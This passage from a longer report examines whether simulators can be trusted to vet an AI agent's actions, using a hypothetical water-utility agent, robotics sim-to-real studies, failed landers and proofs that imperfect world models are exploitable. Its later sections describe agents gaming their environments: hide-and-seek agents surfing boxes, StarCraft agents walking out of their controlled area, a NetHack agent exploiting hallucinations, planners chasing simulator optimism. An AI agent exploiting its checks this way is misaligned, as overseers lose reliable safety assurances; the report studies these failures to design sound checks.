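Some philosophers and earth scientists think such failures should be expected and the word "validated" is part of the problem. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, argue that nobody can show a numerical model of a natural system to be true. Proof is possible in a closed system, such as arithmetic, where every premise is stated. An aquifer or a climate is an open system, which means its model always needs inputs that are only partly known, and something from outside can always interfere.

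If a model predicts that a gauge will read 41 and it does, it doesn't follow that the model is right. A wrong model could give the same answer, especially if two of its errors cancel out.

The town can have this problem with a single pipe. EPANET can calculate the pressure lost to friction as

$$h = kQ^{1.852},$$

where $Q$ is the flow and $k$ depends on the pipe. Say the station supplies water at 61 psi, the town draws 100 litres a second, and 20 psi is lost on the way to the hospital, which therefore gets 41. The engineers' model has the demand 10 percent too high, at 110. When they calibrate it against the gauge, they end up with a $k$ that is 16 percent too low, and the two errors cancel exactly. The model predicts 41 every day and everybody is pleased with it.

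Then a fire crew draws another 50 litres a second from the same pipe. The true pressure loss rises to 42.4 psi, which leaves the hospital with 18.6 psi. The model, which had a perfect record until now, predicts a loss of 40.0 psi and a remaining pressure of 21.0 psi, so a situation that breaks the limit passes the check.

Oreskes and her colleagues think models are most useful for exploring what might happen and for challenging what people already believe. They accept that observations can confirm a model to a degree, and that more varied observations confirm it better. But they reject the step from "it matched the data" to "it is valid", above all when a public decision depends on it. There is some evidence that this problem arises in practice. Konikow (1986), in *Predictive Accuracy of a Ground-Water Model*, re-examined a model of groundwater in central Arizona that had been calibrated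 on about forty years of records, and found that it predicted the following ten years poorly.

In *Model Evaluation: An Adequacy-for-Purpose View* (2020), the philosopher of science Wendy Parker argues that people should judge a model by whether it is adequate for a particular purpose, rather than by whether it is true. A map of the London Underground gets the distances wrong, but passengers can still use it to reach the right station. V&V 40 similarly ties every judgement to a context of use.

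Her view fits the fire example well because it asks only for a model that is adequate for a given decision, not one that is true. The utility that required a 5 psi margin would have rejected a predicted 21.0 psi, so the model would have been adequate for that decision despite its two wrong numbers. It would be inadequate for deciding which pipe to replace, because it has the pipe's friction wrong.

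A sceptic and Parker can agree that the model plus the margin has a good record, and that this record doesn't prove the model true. They differ over what people may reasonably say about cases that haven't come up yet. If something important has changed since last winter, evidence from last winter doesn't support the claim that the model will be adequate next winter. Parker's approach narrows the question of whether past evidence still applies and makes it easier to test, but doesn't remove it. Her approach is the better guide for the proposed rule, since a regulator who waited for a true model would never approve anything, but her test is harder to pass than it sounds.

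### When the agent picks the conditions

According to Parker, a model's adequacy depends on who uses it, how, and in what circumstances, as well as on the model and the thing it represents. An engineer who sizes pipes with EPANET can notice an odd result and call a colleague. An agent that runs EPANET before every command does neither unless someone builds that in. Vetting a utility's simulator for use by engineers therefore doesn't establish that it is adequate for the agent.

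Medicine has a close parallel in machines that automatically adjust a patient's treatment from moment to moment. *Credibility Evidence for Computational Patient Models* applies V&V 40 to the simulated patients that engineers use to develop these controllers for critical care. Each dose changes the patient's state, so the model must then be accurate for the new state.

A short calculation shows why that matters. Let $e(s,a)$ be the simulator's error when the network is in state $s$ and somebody takes action $a$. Engineers measured the average error over past operation, in which each combination occurred with frequency $\mu(s,a)$. Under the agent's policy $\pi$, it occurs with frequency $d_\pi(s,a)$. The average error under the agent is then

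$$\sum_{s,a} d_\pi(s,a)\,e(s,a)\;\le\;\kappa \sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,e(s,a),\qquad \kappa=\max_{s,a}\frac{d_\pi(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}.$$

Suppose the human operators let the main tank fall below a quarter full in one hour out of 1,000. EPANET is off by 10 psi in those hours and by 1 psi in all the others, so its average error is 1.009 psi. The agent correctly learns that low tanks save electricity, and keeps the tank low in one hour out of four. The average error rises to 3.25 psi, even though the simulator hasn't changed.

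Here $\kappa$ is 250, so the old record guarantees only that the new average stays below about 252 psi, which is too loose to be useful. If the operators never let the tank get so low, $\mu$ is zero there and the record guarantees nothing. The agent in this example was trying to reduce pumping costs, which happened to take it into untested conditions. The problem is worse when a planner gains from the simulator's mistakes themselves.

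The utility could fix this by adding the tested range to the rule and refusing any command that would take the network outside the conditions in which crews have compared EPANET with the gauges. A flight instructor's display similarly marks the edge of the flight simulator's validated range. If crews had tested down to a tank 40 percent full, the agent could lower the tank to that level but no further. To get the savings from lower tanks, the utility would first have to test at those levels, with operators standing by.

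The range has too many dimensions to test in full. Twelve valves that can each be open or shut have 4,096 combinations, and testing one a night would take the crews eleven years. Because the same physics applies to every combination, engineers can test a few dozen that are hardest for the model and reason about the others, though the physics doesn't help them find a valve that is recorded as open but is actually shut. A learned model without that physical structure would need denser testing.

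Engineers also have to ask again whether the simulator can be trusted each time the agent changes. A retrained agent may choose different schedules and reach different conditions, so some of the old tests become less relevant even if the pipes and the simulator haven't changed. The European driving rule requires manufacturers to trace results to the exact version of the simulator, and a utility would also have to trace them to the version of the agent.

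### Evidence that would change minds

The most informative test would be a series of blind predictions. Engineers at, say, thirty utilities would state in advance the range of conditions in which they trust their simulator and how large its errors can be. An agent would propose schedules that no operator had used, the simulator would predict the pressures, and crews would carry out the schedules under supervision. Independent people would score the predictions against the measured pressures.

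Supporters of vetted models should lose confidence in them if errors inside the stated range often exceeded the stated bounds. As in the 1996 blackout, experts would have been wrong about a system they knew well. A failure outside the range, like Crater's, should worry supporters less, provided the rule had kept the agent from leaving that range. They should also reconsider if a learned model, tested the same way on the same new schedules, stayed within its bounds as often as the audited model.

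Followers of Oreskes would still say, correctly, that no number of successes can prove a model true. But they accept that evidence can confirm a model to a degree, and accurate predictions for new actions in thirty towns would be much better confirmation than a match with old logs. The confirmation would be stronger still if some of the tests came after mains had been replaced or demand had shifted.

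Parker's view can also be tested, at least as engineers apply it. FDA reviewers and driving authorities judge adequacy case by case, and someone could check how well those judgements held up. If simulators that passed for a stated purpose later served it no better than those that failed, the procedure would be adding little but paperwork. The aviation authorities could probably start this check now, because they have decades of qualification results and flight recorder data to compare them with.

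## How well behaviour found in simulation carries over to the world

Aviation authorities qualify a flight simulator by comparing it with recordings from a real aircraft. The owner of an agent also needs to know whether a policy that does well in the simulator will do well in the world. A close match doesn't guarantee this, because the policy can depend on something an otherwise accurate simulator gets wrong. Policies developed in crude simulators also sometimes work well in the world.

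The best evidence comes from robotics, where researchers can run the same policy in a simulator and on a real table, and a dropped mug does little harm. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, distinguish the reality gap, which is the difference between the simulator and the world, from the performance gap

$$G(\pi) = |J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)|,$$

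where $J$ is the average score of policy $\pi$. The performance gap is the sim-to-real gap that matters to an agent's owner. Engineers can't eliminate the reality gap, and they don't have to if the policy tolerates the differences. No simulator fully captures turbulent air, yet drones trained in simulation have beaten human champions at racing.

### Where the gap comes from

Contact between objects is one of the hardest things to simulate. Suppose a robot learns to lift a 300-gram mug between two fingers, and its training penalises needless force. If the coefficient of friction is $\mu$, each finger has to press with a force of at least

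$$F = \frac{mg}{2\mu}.$$

With the simulator's friction coefficient of 0.6, holding the mug takes about 2.5 newtons, so the policy learns to press with 3. But the real mug is wet and its coefficient is 0.3, so holding it takes 4.9 newtons, and it slips out of the robot's grip. A single coefficient also can't fully describe real contact, because materials deform and friction changes with speed. Most simulators leave out these effects to run faster.

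Sensors and motors add errors of their own. Simulators often add random noise of a fixed size to sensor readings, while real noise varies with the surface, the light and the robot's movement. Real motors take time to respond, and messages arrive late or get lost. A gripper moving at half a metre per second travels 2.5 centimetres during a 50-millisecond delay, enough to miss the mug's handle.

Even small visual differences between a simulation and the world can affect how well behaviour carries over. In *PolaRiS*, Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025) combined real robot movements with simulated pictures and concluded that visual differences, some as slight as missing shadows between objects, were the main source of error in their set-up. Yang, Eppner and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, cite earlier work in which changes in lighting and camera position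 cut success rates by 30 to 50 percent.

Some things are missing from the simulator altogether, such as the drop in a robot's battery voltage under load, the wear on its gears, and the safety stops that real robots often have. Similarly, EPANET can't show the pressure wave that runs through the pipes when a valve slams shut, because it calculates flows as if every change had already settled.

### Fitting, randomising and mixing in real data

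One remedy is to fit the simulator to measurements. Engineers record a real robot's actions and the states $s_t^{\text{real}}$ that followed, replay the same actions in the simulator, and adjust friction, mass and delays to reduce the error

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert s_t^{\text{sim}} - s_t^{\text{real}}\rVert^2.$$

For the mug, this would move $\mu$ from 0.6 towards 0.3. It can't repair a simulator with the wrong structure, such as one that treats a soft object as rigid. In that case engineers sometimes train a neural network to correct the simulator's output. The corrected simulator may be more accurate, but an auditor can no longer read all of it, so under STRICT someone would have to vet the correction by testing it.

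Another remedy, domain randomisation, varies the simulator's parameters at random during training. Developers might draw a new friction coefficient between 0.2 and 0.8 for every practice attempt, along with new lighting, masses and delays. A policy that presses with 7.4 newtons can hold every mug in that range, though it might crush a paper cup. However, training usually rewards the average result, so the policy may settle for a weaker grip, such as 5 newtons, which would drop the slipperiest 16 percent of the simulated mugs. Some policies avoid this trade-off by learning to infer the friction from what happens and adjust their grip. None of this protects against a mug with friction outside the range, or against a kind of variation that nobody thought to include.

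Developers can also mix simulated practice with real data. In *WorldComposer*, Lu, Shen and colleagues (2026) generated simulated rooms from panoramic photographs, then made versions with different layouts and objects. They trained the same type of policy on several mixtures of demonstrations and tested it on real robot arms that set tableware, opened a microwave and folded cloth.

| Demonstrations used in training | Success in new scenes | Success with new objects |
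|---|---|---|
| 50 real | 33% | 27% |
| 50 simulated, in replicas of the real scene | 33% | 25% |
| 100 real | 37% | 35% |
| 50 real, 50 in replicas | 33% | 35% |
| 50 real, 50 with random lighting and textures | 48% | 40% |
| 50 real, 50 in varied scenes with varied objects | 55% | 48% |

Simulated demonstrations alone did about as well as the same number of real ones. For new scenes, adding variety helped but adding replicas didn't, so a faithful copy of one room may not be the best place to train. Each percentage comes from only 60 real attempts, so 37 and 55 percent represent 22 and 33 successes. A policy that fails nearly half the time is also far too unreliable for important work.

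Policies trained in simulation can transfer much better on easier tasks. In *SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026), policies trained entirely in scenes rebuilt from video succeeded in 99 percent of real attempts at putting a pot on a stove and 100 percent at stacking dishes. For a harder task, storing a marker pen, adding some real demonstrations raised one policy's success from 60 to 92 percent. The sim-to-real gap therefore depends on the task as well as the simulator, so a single figure for it would mean little.

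### Scoring a simulator

Developers often want a simulator to tell them which of several policies is best, before they spend weeks testing all of them on real robots. Researchers use two standard measures of how well it does this. Suppose there are $N$ policies, and policy $i$ scores $R_i$ in reality and $S_i$ in simulation. The Pearson correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)(S_i-\bar S)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (S_i-\bar S)^2}},$$

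where $\bar R$ and $\bar S$ are the averages. It equals 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 when there is no linear relationship.

The mean maximum rank violation looks at the order of the policies. For each policy, researchers find all the others that the simulation puts on the wrong side of it, and note the largest real difference in score among those pairs. They then average over the policies:

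$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \max_j |R_i-R_j|\cdot \mathbf{1}[\,i \text{ and } j \text{ are in the wrong order}\,].$$

A perfect ranking gives 0. Here is an example with three policies:

| Policy | Success in reality | Success in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The numerator of the correlation formula is 0.135 and the denominator is 0.153, so $r$ is 0.88. Despite this high correlation, a developer who relied on the simulation would release B, which fails twice as often as A. The rank violation measures this kind of error. The simulation ranks A and B in the wrong order, and they differ by 0.2 in reality, while C is ranked correctly, so the rank violation is $(0.2 + 0.2 + 0)/3$, or 0.13.

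A constant bias affects neither the correlation nor the rank violation. If a simulator added 0.15 to every real score, the correlation would be 1 and the rank violation 0, but a policy that really succeeds 80 percent of the time would appear to succeed 95 percent of the time. This wouldn't change which policy ranks best, but a regulator who relied on the simulated score and set a pass mark of 90 percent would pass a policy that should fail.

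### Simulators made by hand, by scanning and by learning

Hand-built simulators can rank current robot policies poorly. Jain and colleagues used LIBERO, a popular benchmark with hand-made scenes, to test generalist policies, which take camera images and a written instruction and can attempt many tasks. Nearly all scored between 90 and 95 percent, although their performance on real robots ranged from bad to good.

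PolaRiS instead uses software to turn a few minutes of video of a real room into a three-dimensional scene, and an ordinary physics engine calculates the contacts. Jain and colleagues rebuilt six real scenes this way and compared four policies in each, with 20 real and 50 simulated attempts per policy. The correlation between real and simulated results averaged 0.9 and was 0.81 in the worst scene.

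These results required briefly retraining every policy on about 350 demonstrations from other simulated scenes to adapt it to simulated images. Without this step, the correlation was too low to rank the policies. Under TEST, a developer who did this would submit a slightly altered copy of the policy, and somebody would have to check that the alteration didn't matter.

SimFoundry, which also combines rebuilt scenes with a physics engine, doesn't need the extra training. Ranawaka and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.911 and a rank violation of only 0.018 across five types of policy and seven tasks. When they ran PolaRiS without its retraining step, its correlation was more than 0.59 lower than SimFoundry's.

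WorldComposer reported a correlation of 0.91 between results in simulation and in reality, using four types of policy, each tested at four levels of novelty, from familiar scenes to new scenes with new objects. Some of that agreement may come from the differences between levels, because new objects make a task harder both in simulation and in reality. This raises the correlation even if the simulator is less reliable for comparing policies within a level.

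In *H2RBench*, Xiao, Zhan and colleagues (2026) report a similar correlation, 0.89, for four methods of teaching robots from videos of people. They trained separate policies for the simulator and the real robot, so the result is about which teaching method works best and doesn't show that any particular policy behaves the same way in both.

Learned simulators, which are video models that generate what a robot's cameras would see given its next action, were clearly behind until recently. When Jain and colleagues tried an open-source one in 2025, objects changed unrealistically as the robot handled them, and the rank violation was 0.22.

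Learned simulators suit surgery because soft tissue is difficult to describe with equations. In *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK*, Zbinden, Nelson and colleagues (2025) trained a video model on recordings from a surgical robot and used it to test three kinds of policy, each when half trained and when fully trained. The policies performed four tasks on a practice pad, including passing a needle between grippers and tying a knot. The correlation between results in the simulator and on the real robot was 0.718 when people judged the generated videos and 0.756 when a program did.

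The simulated success rates were too high by 14 percentage points on average. Sometimes a needle in the simulation snapped into a gripper that should have missed it. A video model trained only on successful surgery tends to show success, and the excess rose to 32.5 points when Zbinden and colleagues left failed attempts out of the training data.

This is a general problem, since robot recordings consist mostly of successes. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, try to correct it by altering the actions in successful recordings. They then reward the model for generating videos that follow the altered actions and look physically plausible. This requires no film of real failures, but a plausible failure may still differ from what would happen in the world.

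The strongest result so far also comes from a learned simulator. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested eight policies in a video model, starting from the first camera images of real trials in RoboArena, a large benchmark for robot arms. A language model scored each of the 4,186 generated attempts from 0 to 5. The average scores had a correlation of 0.989 with the real leaderboard. With only eight policies, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.94 to 0.998. The evaluation took 100 hours of computing on one type of AI chip.

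Learned simulators can now rank policies well without anyone having to write down the physics. This supports Yang and others who want agents to practise in learned models, and it weakens any claim that only human-readable simulators are useful for testing.

The marking scheme makes the result less useful for safety. The video model fails mainly when the robot touches an object, which may then fall apart or change shape in the video. An attempt that fails at this point still gets 3 marks out of 5 because the policy reached the right object. Better policies reach the right object more often, so the ranking can be right even if the video model can't show whether the grasp would have held. When Jeon and colleagues counted only complete successes, the correlation fell to 0.901. The language model also scored attempts about one mark higher than people did, and sometimes gave full marks when nothing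 in the scene had changed.

### What a high correlation leaves open

These studies measure average success, but safety specifications are often about rare harm. Suppose a robot arm does something dangerous once in every 1,000 attempts. The PolaRiS study had 480 real attempts across all its policies and scenes, so there is a 62 percent chance that none of them would have shown this behaviour. The simulator might also leave out the danger, because a scene scored on whether the mug ends up on the plate doesn't need to include a child's hand.

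A good correlation across policies is also weak evidence that a simulator can predict the outcome of a single action. Suppose a policy succeeds in 80 of 100 attempts, both in reality and in simulation, but the simulated failures fall at random, independently of the real ones. The simulator gives exactly the right success rate, but as a pre-action check it would, on average, stop only 4 of the 20 real failures and block 16 of the 80 attempts that would have gone well. Someone applying TEST could be satisfied with this simulator, but someone applying CHECK should reject it. Researchers can't detect this problem from correlations alone and need to compare the simulation with reality attempt by attempt.

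Studies usually test only a few policies in both simulation and the real world. If four policies' simulated and real scores are unrelated and follow a bell curve, their correlation will still be 0.9 or more about one time in 20. PolaRiS found high correlations in all six of its scenes, which is unlikely to be luck. But it used the same four policies in every scene, so it is weaker evidence of how well the simulator would rank a very different fifth policy.

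It is also hard to know how far the results extend beyond familiar places. When Jeon and colleagues edited their starting images to show spacecraft interiors, mines and operating theatres, the correlation fell only slightly, from 0.989 to 0.970. But they were still comparing against the leaderboard from ordinary rooms, and they didn't test the robots in the new settings. The result shows that changing the background barely affected the ranking, but not that the policies would work in those places.

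Finally, nobody had designed these policies to score well in the simulator used to judge them. The correlation could be much weaker among policies that a planner had selected from millions by their simulated scores, since some would score well because of the simulator's errors. PolaRiS reports a mild problem of this kind. A few hundred steps of training on simulated data improved the correlation, but training for too long made it worse.

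### Two landers that simulations didn't save

Spacecraft landings demand much more of a simulator, because engineers can't rehearse the whole descent on the real planet and the software gets only one attempt. On 19 October 2016, the European Space Agency's lander Schiaparelli was descending to Mars when its parachute opened and it began to swing faster than its rotation sensor could measure. The sensor gave its maximum reading for about a second. According to the agency's *Schiaparelli Anomaly Inquiry* (2017), the software added up these readings and calculated that the lander was almost upside down, an error of about 165 degrees.

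The radar then measured the distance to the ground along its beam. To get the altitude, the software multiplied this distance by the cosine of the estimated tilt. The cosine of 165 degrees is about −0.97, so the calculated altitude was negative, and the software had no check to reject an altitude below the ground. While Schiaparelli was still about 3.7 kilometres up, the software released the parachute, fired the thrusters for three seconds and behaved as if the lander had reached the ground.

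The inquiry found several causes, including poor handling of the saturated sensor and a parachute model that allowed too little uncertainty, which led engineers to expect much gentler motion. They had varied the conditions in their simulations, but the range was too narrow, and domain randomisation has the same weakness. A simulation of the control system did reproduce the negative altitude, but only after the crash, when the agency knew to feed it the faulty readings.

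The Japanese company ispace lost its Hakuto-R lander on the Moon in April 2023. The company reported that May that the lander's measured altitude had jumped suddenly as it flew over a cliff about 3 kilometres high at the rim of a crater. The measurement was correct, but the software was designed to discard readings that differed too much from its own estimate, so it treated the sensor as broken. When the estimate reached zero, the lander was still about 5 kilometres above the surface. It continued to descend slowly until it ran out of fuel, and then fell.

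The company had run many landing simulations, but it changed the landing site after finishing the main design review in 2021, and the simulations didn't properly include the terrain on the new route. Spacecraft had already mapped the Moon's surface in detail, so the mistake had little to do with the limits of physics. It resembles the misuse of Crater before the loss of Columbia, because in both cases engineers tested software for one situation and then used it in another.

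Hakuto-R also shows a weakness of run-time monitors, which both the first and third camps rely on. Its software compared the observations with the predictions and detected that they disagreed, but then used the predictions, which were wrong. A monitor needs either further evidence to decide whether the sensor or the model has failed, or an action that is safe in both cases, and a lander running out of fuel has few such actions.

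We can't infer from two crashes how often simulation-tested landers fail, and others, including Perseverance, have landed safely. But the robot studies could easily miss failures like these. The software might have had an excellent average score across thousands of simulated descents, yet one event outside the simulated range was enough to destroy the lander.

### An experiment that could settle it

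Researchers could test whether simulators are good enough for CHECK by comparing the predictions for each attempt with what the robot actually does. They would need perhaps thirty robot policies, including some that developers chose for their high simulated scores. Before each real attempt, the researchers would copy the exact starting position into an audited simulator and a learned one, and record what each predicted. Eggs, full glasses and a foam hand with force sensors could stand in for things a robot mustn't damage. Some of the objects and lighting should be new to both simulators.

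The main measure would be the share of harmful attempts that each simulator flagged in advance. If a simulator flagged all of 300 harmful attempts, researchers could be 95 percent confident that it misses no more than about 1 percent of such cases. They would also have to count false alarms, because a simulator that flagged every action would score perfectly on the first measure.

If both simulators ranked the policies well but missed many of the harmful attempts, developers could keep using them to choose between policies, but CHECK would lose much of its justification. If the audited simulator caught nearly all the harm and the learned one didn't, especially with new objects, that would be strong evidence for requiring vetted models. If the learned simulator did just as well on the new objects and on the policies chosen for their simulated scores, it would be hard to justify banning it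 on the grounds that people can't read it.

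## What happens when a planner optimises against a flawed simulator

A planner picks plans for their simulated scores, which nobody had done with the policies in the robot studies. Some plans score highly only because of errors in the model, and researchers call it model exploitation when such errors lead the planner to choose a worse plan. This requires no intent to cheat, because an error in a plan's favour raises its score just as a real improvement does.

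### Agents that found the bugs

In 2020 researchers at OpenAI described a game of hide-and-seek between two teams of simulated agents, which learned by trial and error in a playground with movable boxes, ramps and walls. Eventually the seekers learned to climb onto a box and "surf" it to the hiders' shelter, because the simulation let agents move themselves even when they weren't touching the ground. The hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at an angle that sent it through the wall and out of the game. In an early version without an outer boundary, the hiders picked up a wall and kept running away behind it indefinitely.

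The physics came from MuJoCo, a hand-written engine that many robotics researchers use. Although people could read its equations, the team still learned about these loopholes from the agents.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects this case and 25 others, most of them from the researchers involved. In another, a team wanted agents to learn to fight battles in the video game StarCraft II. The scores rose as hoped, but when somebody watched a battle, it turned out that the agents had learned to walk out of the area where they had control. The game's built-in AI then took over and fought for them.

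Agents can also exploit flaws in learned simulators. In 2018 David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent to dodge fireballs in a neural network's imitation of the video game Doom. The agent found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from firing and made half-formed fireballs disappear. The same movements don't have these effects in the real game.

In a more recent case, Sommer and Schilling (2026, *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*) trained a planner through a learned model of a robot arm that moves cubes. When they examined the failures, they found that the model predicted cubes would "magically" attach to an arm that had missed them. They retrained the model on the planner's failures, then retrained the planner. Success rose from 93 to 95 percent with one world model and from 85 to 93 percent with another. False grasps became much rarer in the first model, but Sommer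 and Schilling say that retraining doesn't eliminate exploitation.

An environment can also seem sound because nobody has searched it hard enough to find its flaws. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2024 agent for the dungeon game NetHack that had to find a character called the Oracle several levels down. It succeeded 40 percent of the time, a rate no earlier method had reached, by staying on the first level and eating a mould that causes hallucinations. Every monster's appearance then kept changing at random until one beside the agent looked like the Oracle. Weaker learning methods had never found this trick. Similarly, even if a utility shows that last year's planner couldn't exploit its simulator, a stronger planner this year might.

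The fault in NetHack was in the test for success, so a better model of the dungeon wouldn't have fixed it. In 2002 researchers let an evolutionary search rewire a real circuit, with no simulator, until it produced a steady signal. The scoring rule rewarded any signal that looked steady for two milliseconds, and the search built a radio receiver that picked up signals from nearby computers. A utility with a perfect simulator would still have to get its safety specification right.

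### How search magnifies small errors

A planner that compares enough plans can exploit a simulator's ordinary random error, even if the simulator has no major bug. In the 90 hydrant readings, EPANET overestimated the hospital's pressure by at most 4 psi, so the utility requires a predicted 25 psi to be sure of a real 20. Errors that average zero, with a standard deviation of 1.6 psi, would be consistent with those readings.

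Now suppose that every schedule the agent can find would really give the hospital 18 psi, which is too low. The agent picks the schedule with the highest predicted pressure. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the average result is:

| Schedules compared | Overestimate for the chosen schedule | Its predicted pressure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 psi | 18.0 psi |
| 10 | 2.5 psi | 20.5 psi |
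| 1,000 | 5.2 psi | 23.2 psi |
| 1,000,000 | 7.8 psi | 25.8 psi |

With a million schedules, the chosen one passes, even though EPANET's accuracy has not changed. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. It applies under CHECK as well as STRICT. A single bad schedule has about one chance in 165,000 of passing, so an agent that can submit a million of them would almost certainly get one through if their errors were independent. In practice, similar schedules share much of their error, so a million of them offer far fewer independent chances.

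Many planners don't wait for a lucky error, because they can calculate which small change to a plan would improve its predicted result. Write the predicted cost of a plan $a$ as

$$C_{\text{pred}}(a) = C_{\text{true}}(a) - u(a),$$

where $u$ is the model's optimism about that plan. A change can lower the predicted cost by lowering the true cost or by raising the optimism, and the planner can't tell which it has done.

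*CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects. Its planner used a learned model to steer a simulated four-legged robot through a maze, and a physics engine served as the real environment. The planner adjusted each plan in up to 90 small steps. The first 10 steps cut the true error, a measure of how far the robot ended up from its target, from 25.3 to 23.0, but by step 90 it had risen slightly to 23.4. The predicted error kept falling, and the amount by which it understated the true error nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7.

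The next test measured how often the model could pick the best of eight plans from the same starting point. When the plans were recorded movements, it picked the best one 27 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing. When each plan came from a long search using the model, it did so 12 percent of the time. The model was still useful for comparing recorded movements, but it was no better than chance at comparing plans that the planner had optimised against it.

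Further optimisation can also lower a policy's real score without raising its predicted score. Ariq and Ahmad (2026), in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, used learned models to score 45 policies for a simulated running robot and 45 for a simulated walking one. The models ranked the policies well, with rank correlations of 0.96 and 0.80, partly because a model that makes the same error about two policies still puts them in the right order. They then trained ten policies for each robot further inside the model. The real scores of these policies fell by 22 and 29 points on average, on tasks where the original policies had scored between about 24 and 171. Their predicted scores did not rise on average, so checking only for suspiciously high predictions would have missed the decline.

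### Why some plans must come out in the wrong order

Bhamidipaty and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, give model exploitation a precise definition. Let $J(\pi)$ be the average total score of policy $\pi$, with later steps counting for less. A simulator is exploitable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) > J_{\text{sim}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{real}}(\pi) < J_{\text{real}}(\pi').$$

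In other words, the simulator puts them in the wrong order.

Suppose the water agent scores between 0 and 1 each hour. It scores 0 if the hospital runs short of water, and otherwise scores higher when the electricity bill is lower. A steady pumping schedule scores 0.90 an hour. A harder pumping schedule sends more water through an old main and scores 0.95. EPANET has no equation for bursts, but the real main has a 2 percent chance of bursting in each hour of hard pumping, and the agent scores 0 from then on if it bursts. Each hour counts for $\gamma = 10/11$ as much as the one before, which gives an effective horizon of $1/(1-\gamma) = 11$ hours.

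| Schedule | Total score in the simulator | Average total score in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | 9.90 | 9.90 |
| Hard | 10.45 | 8.71 |

The agent chooses hard pumping, and EPANET's equations are correct for every hour in which the main is intact.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues prove that, on any rich set of policies, a simplified simulator must reverse at least one pair of policies in this way, with two exceptions. A set counts as rich if it contains at least one policy together with all the slight variations on it. The exceptions are a simulator that gives every policy the same score, and so is useless for choosing between them, and one that ranks all the policies exactly as reality does.

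The proof concerns how small changes to a policy affect its simulated and real scores. Suppose a policy sets how often to run pumps A and B. Running A slightly more adds 2 points to the simulated score and 1 to the real score. Running B slightly more adds 1 point to the simulated score and 2 to the real score. If the agent runs A slightly more and B slightly less, its simulated score rises by 1 while its real score falls by 1, so the simulator ranks the old and new policies in the wrong order. To rule out every such change, the simulated and real scores would have to rise fastest in the same direction at every policy. Bhamidipaty and colleagues show that the two scores would then rank all policies identically.

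Training the agent to a high standard first doesn't avoid the problem, because the theorem also covers the set of all nearly optimal policies. But if the utility limits the agent to a short list, such as ten approved schedules, the simulator may well rank them all correctly, though no general result guarantees it.

### How far ahead a planner can safely look

Many reversals are too small to matter, so Bhamidipaty and colleagues also define a looser standard. A simulator is $\varepsilon$-exploitable if it reverses some pair of policies by a wide margin, meaning that one is better by more than $\varepsilon$ in the simulator and the other is better by more than $\varepsilon$ in reality. They prove that this can't happen if the effective horizon is no longer than

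$$H = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

$H$ is the safe horizon, in steps. The score for each step must lie between 0 and 1, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest reversal that people will tolerate, so $\varepsilon = 1$ means one perfect hour of water supply. The simulator's worst-case error is $\delta$. To find it, one takes every possible state and action, compares the probabilities that the simulator and reality give to what happens next, and notes the largest disagreement about any event. (In Dalrymple and colleagues' bound on how long a model stays right, $\varepsilon$ stood for the model's error, which is closer to $\delta$ here.)

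The formula comes from the simulation lemma, a result that Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh published in 2002. It limits how far a policy's score in a model can be from its real score. In the tightest version, with an effective horizon of $h$ steps, the difference is at most

$$B = \frac{h(h-1)\delta}{1+(h-1)\delta}.$$

Suppose the simulator ranks two policies in the wrong order, and the gap between them is more than $\varepsilon$ both in the simulator and in reality. Then its errors on the two policies must add up to more than $2\varepsilon$, so at least one error exceeds $\varepsilon$. This is impossible if the error bound $B$ is at most $\varepsilon$. Setting $B = \varepsilon$ and solving for $h$ gives $H$.

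With $\varepsilon = 1$, the formula simplifies to $H = 1 + 1/\sqrt{\delta}$. For the water agent, which acts once an hour, this gives:

| Worst-case error $\delta$ | Safe horizon |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.8 hours |
| 0.01 | 11 hours |
| 0.0019 | 24 hours |
| 0.0001 | 101 hours |

Cutting the simulator's error a hundredfold, from 0.01 to 0.0001, extends the safe horizon only about ninefold. The possible damage grows roughly with the square of the horizon, because a longer plan has more steps where the simulator can be wrong, and each mistake can spoil more of the steps that follow. To plan a week ahead, the utility would need a simulator with a worst-case error of about one in 28,000.

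The guarantee is also limited, because it rules out only cases where a schedule is much better than another in the simulator but much worse in reality. A schedule that looks slightly better in the simulator could still be much worse in reality. Within the safe horizon, the simulation lemma limits the loss from choosing the simulator's top-scoring schedule to $2\varepsilon$, here two hours of supply.

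### What this means for an audited simulator

The theorem doesn't depend on where a simulator came from, so it applies both to an EPANET model that engineers have fully audited and to a neural network trained on pump logs. An audit can make the errors smaller and easier to repair, but it can't make a simulator safe to optimise against without limit. Supporters of STRICT therefore can't use exploitation as an objection to learned models alone. None of the experiments above compares how badly planners exploit an audited simulator and a learned one of similar accuracy.

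The other difficulty is that no amount of sampling can measure $\delta$, the worst error over all situations. Suppose the utility compares EPANET with the real network in 10,000 hours of ordinary operation and the two agree every time. In one situation that never came up, a large pump starts against a corroded main that has a 30 percent chance of bursting. EPANET puts that chance at zero, so $\delta$ is at least 0.3 and the safe horizon is under three hours, despite the 10,000 hours of agreement.

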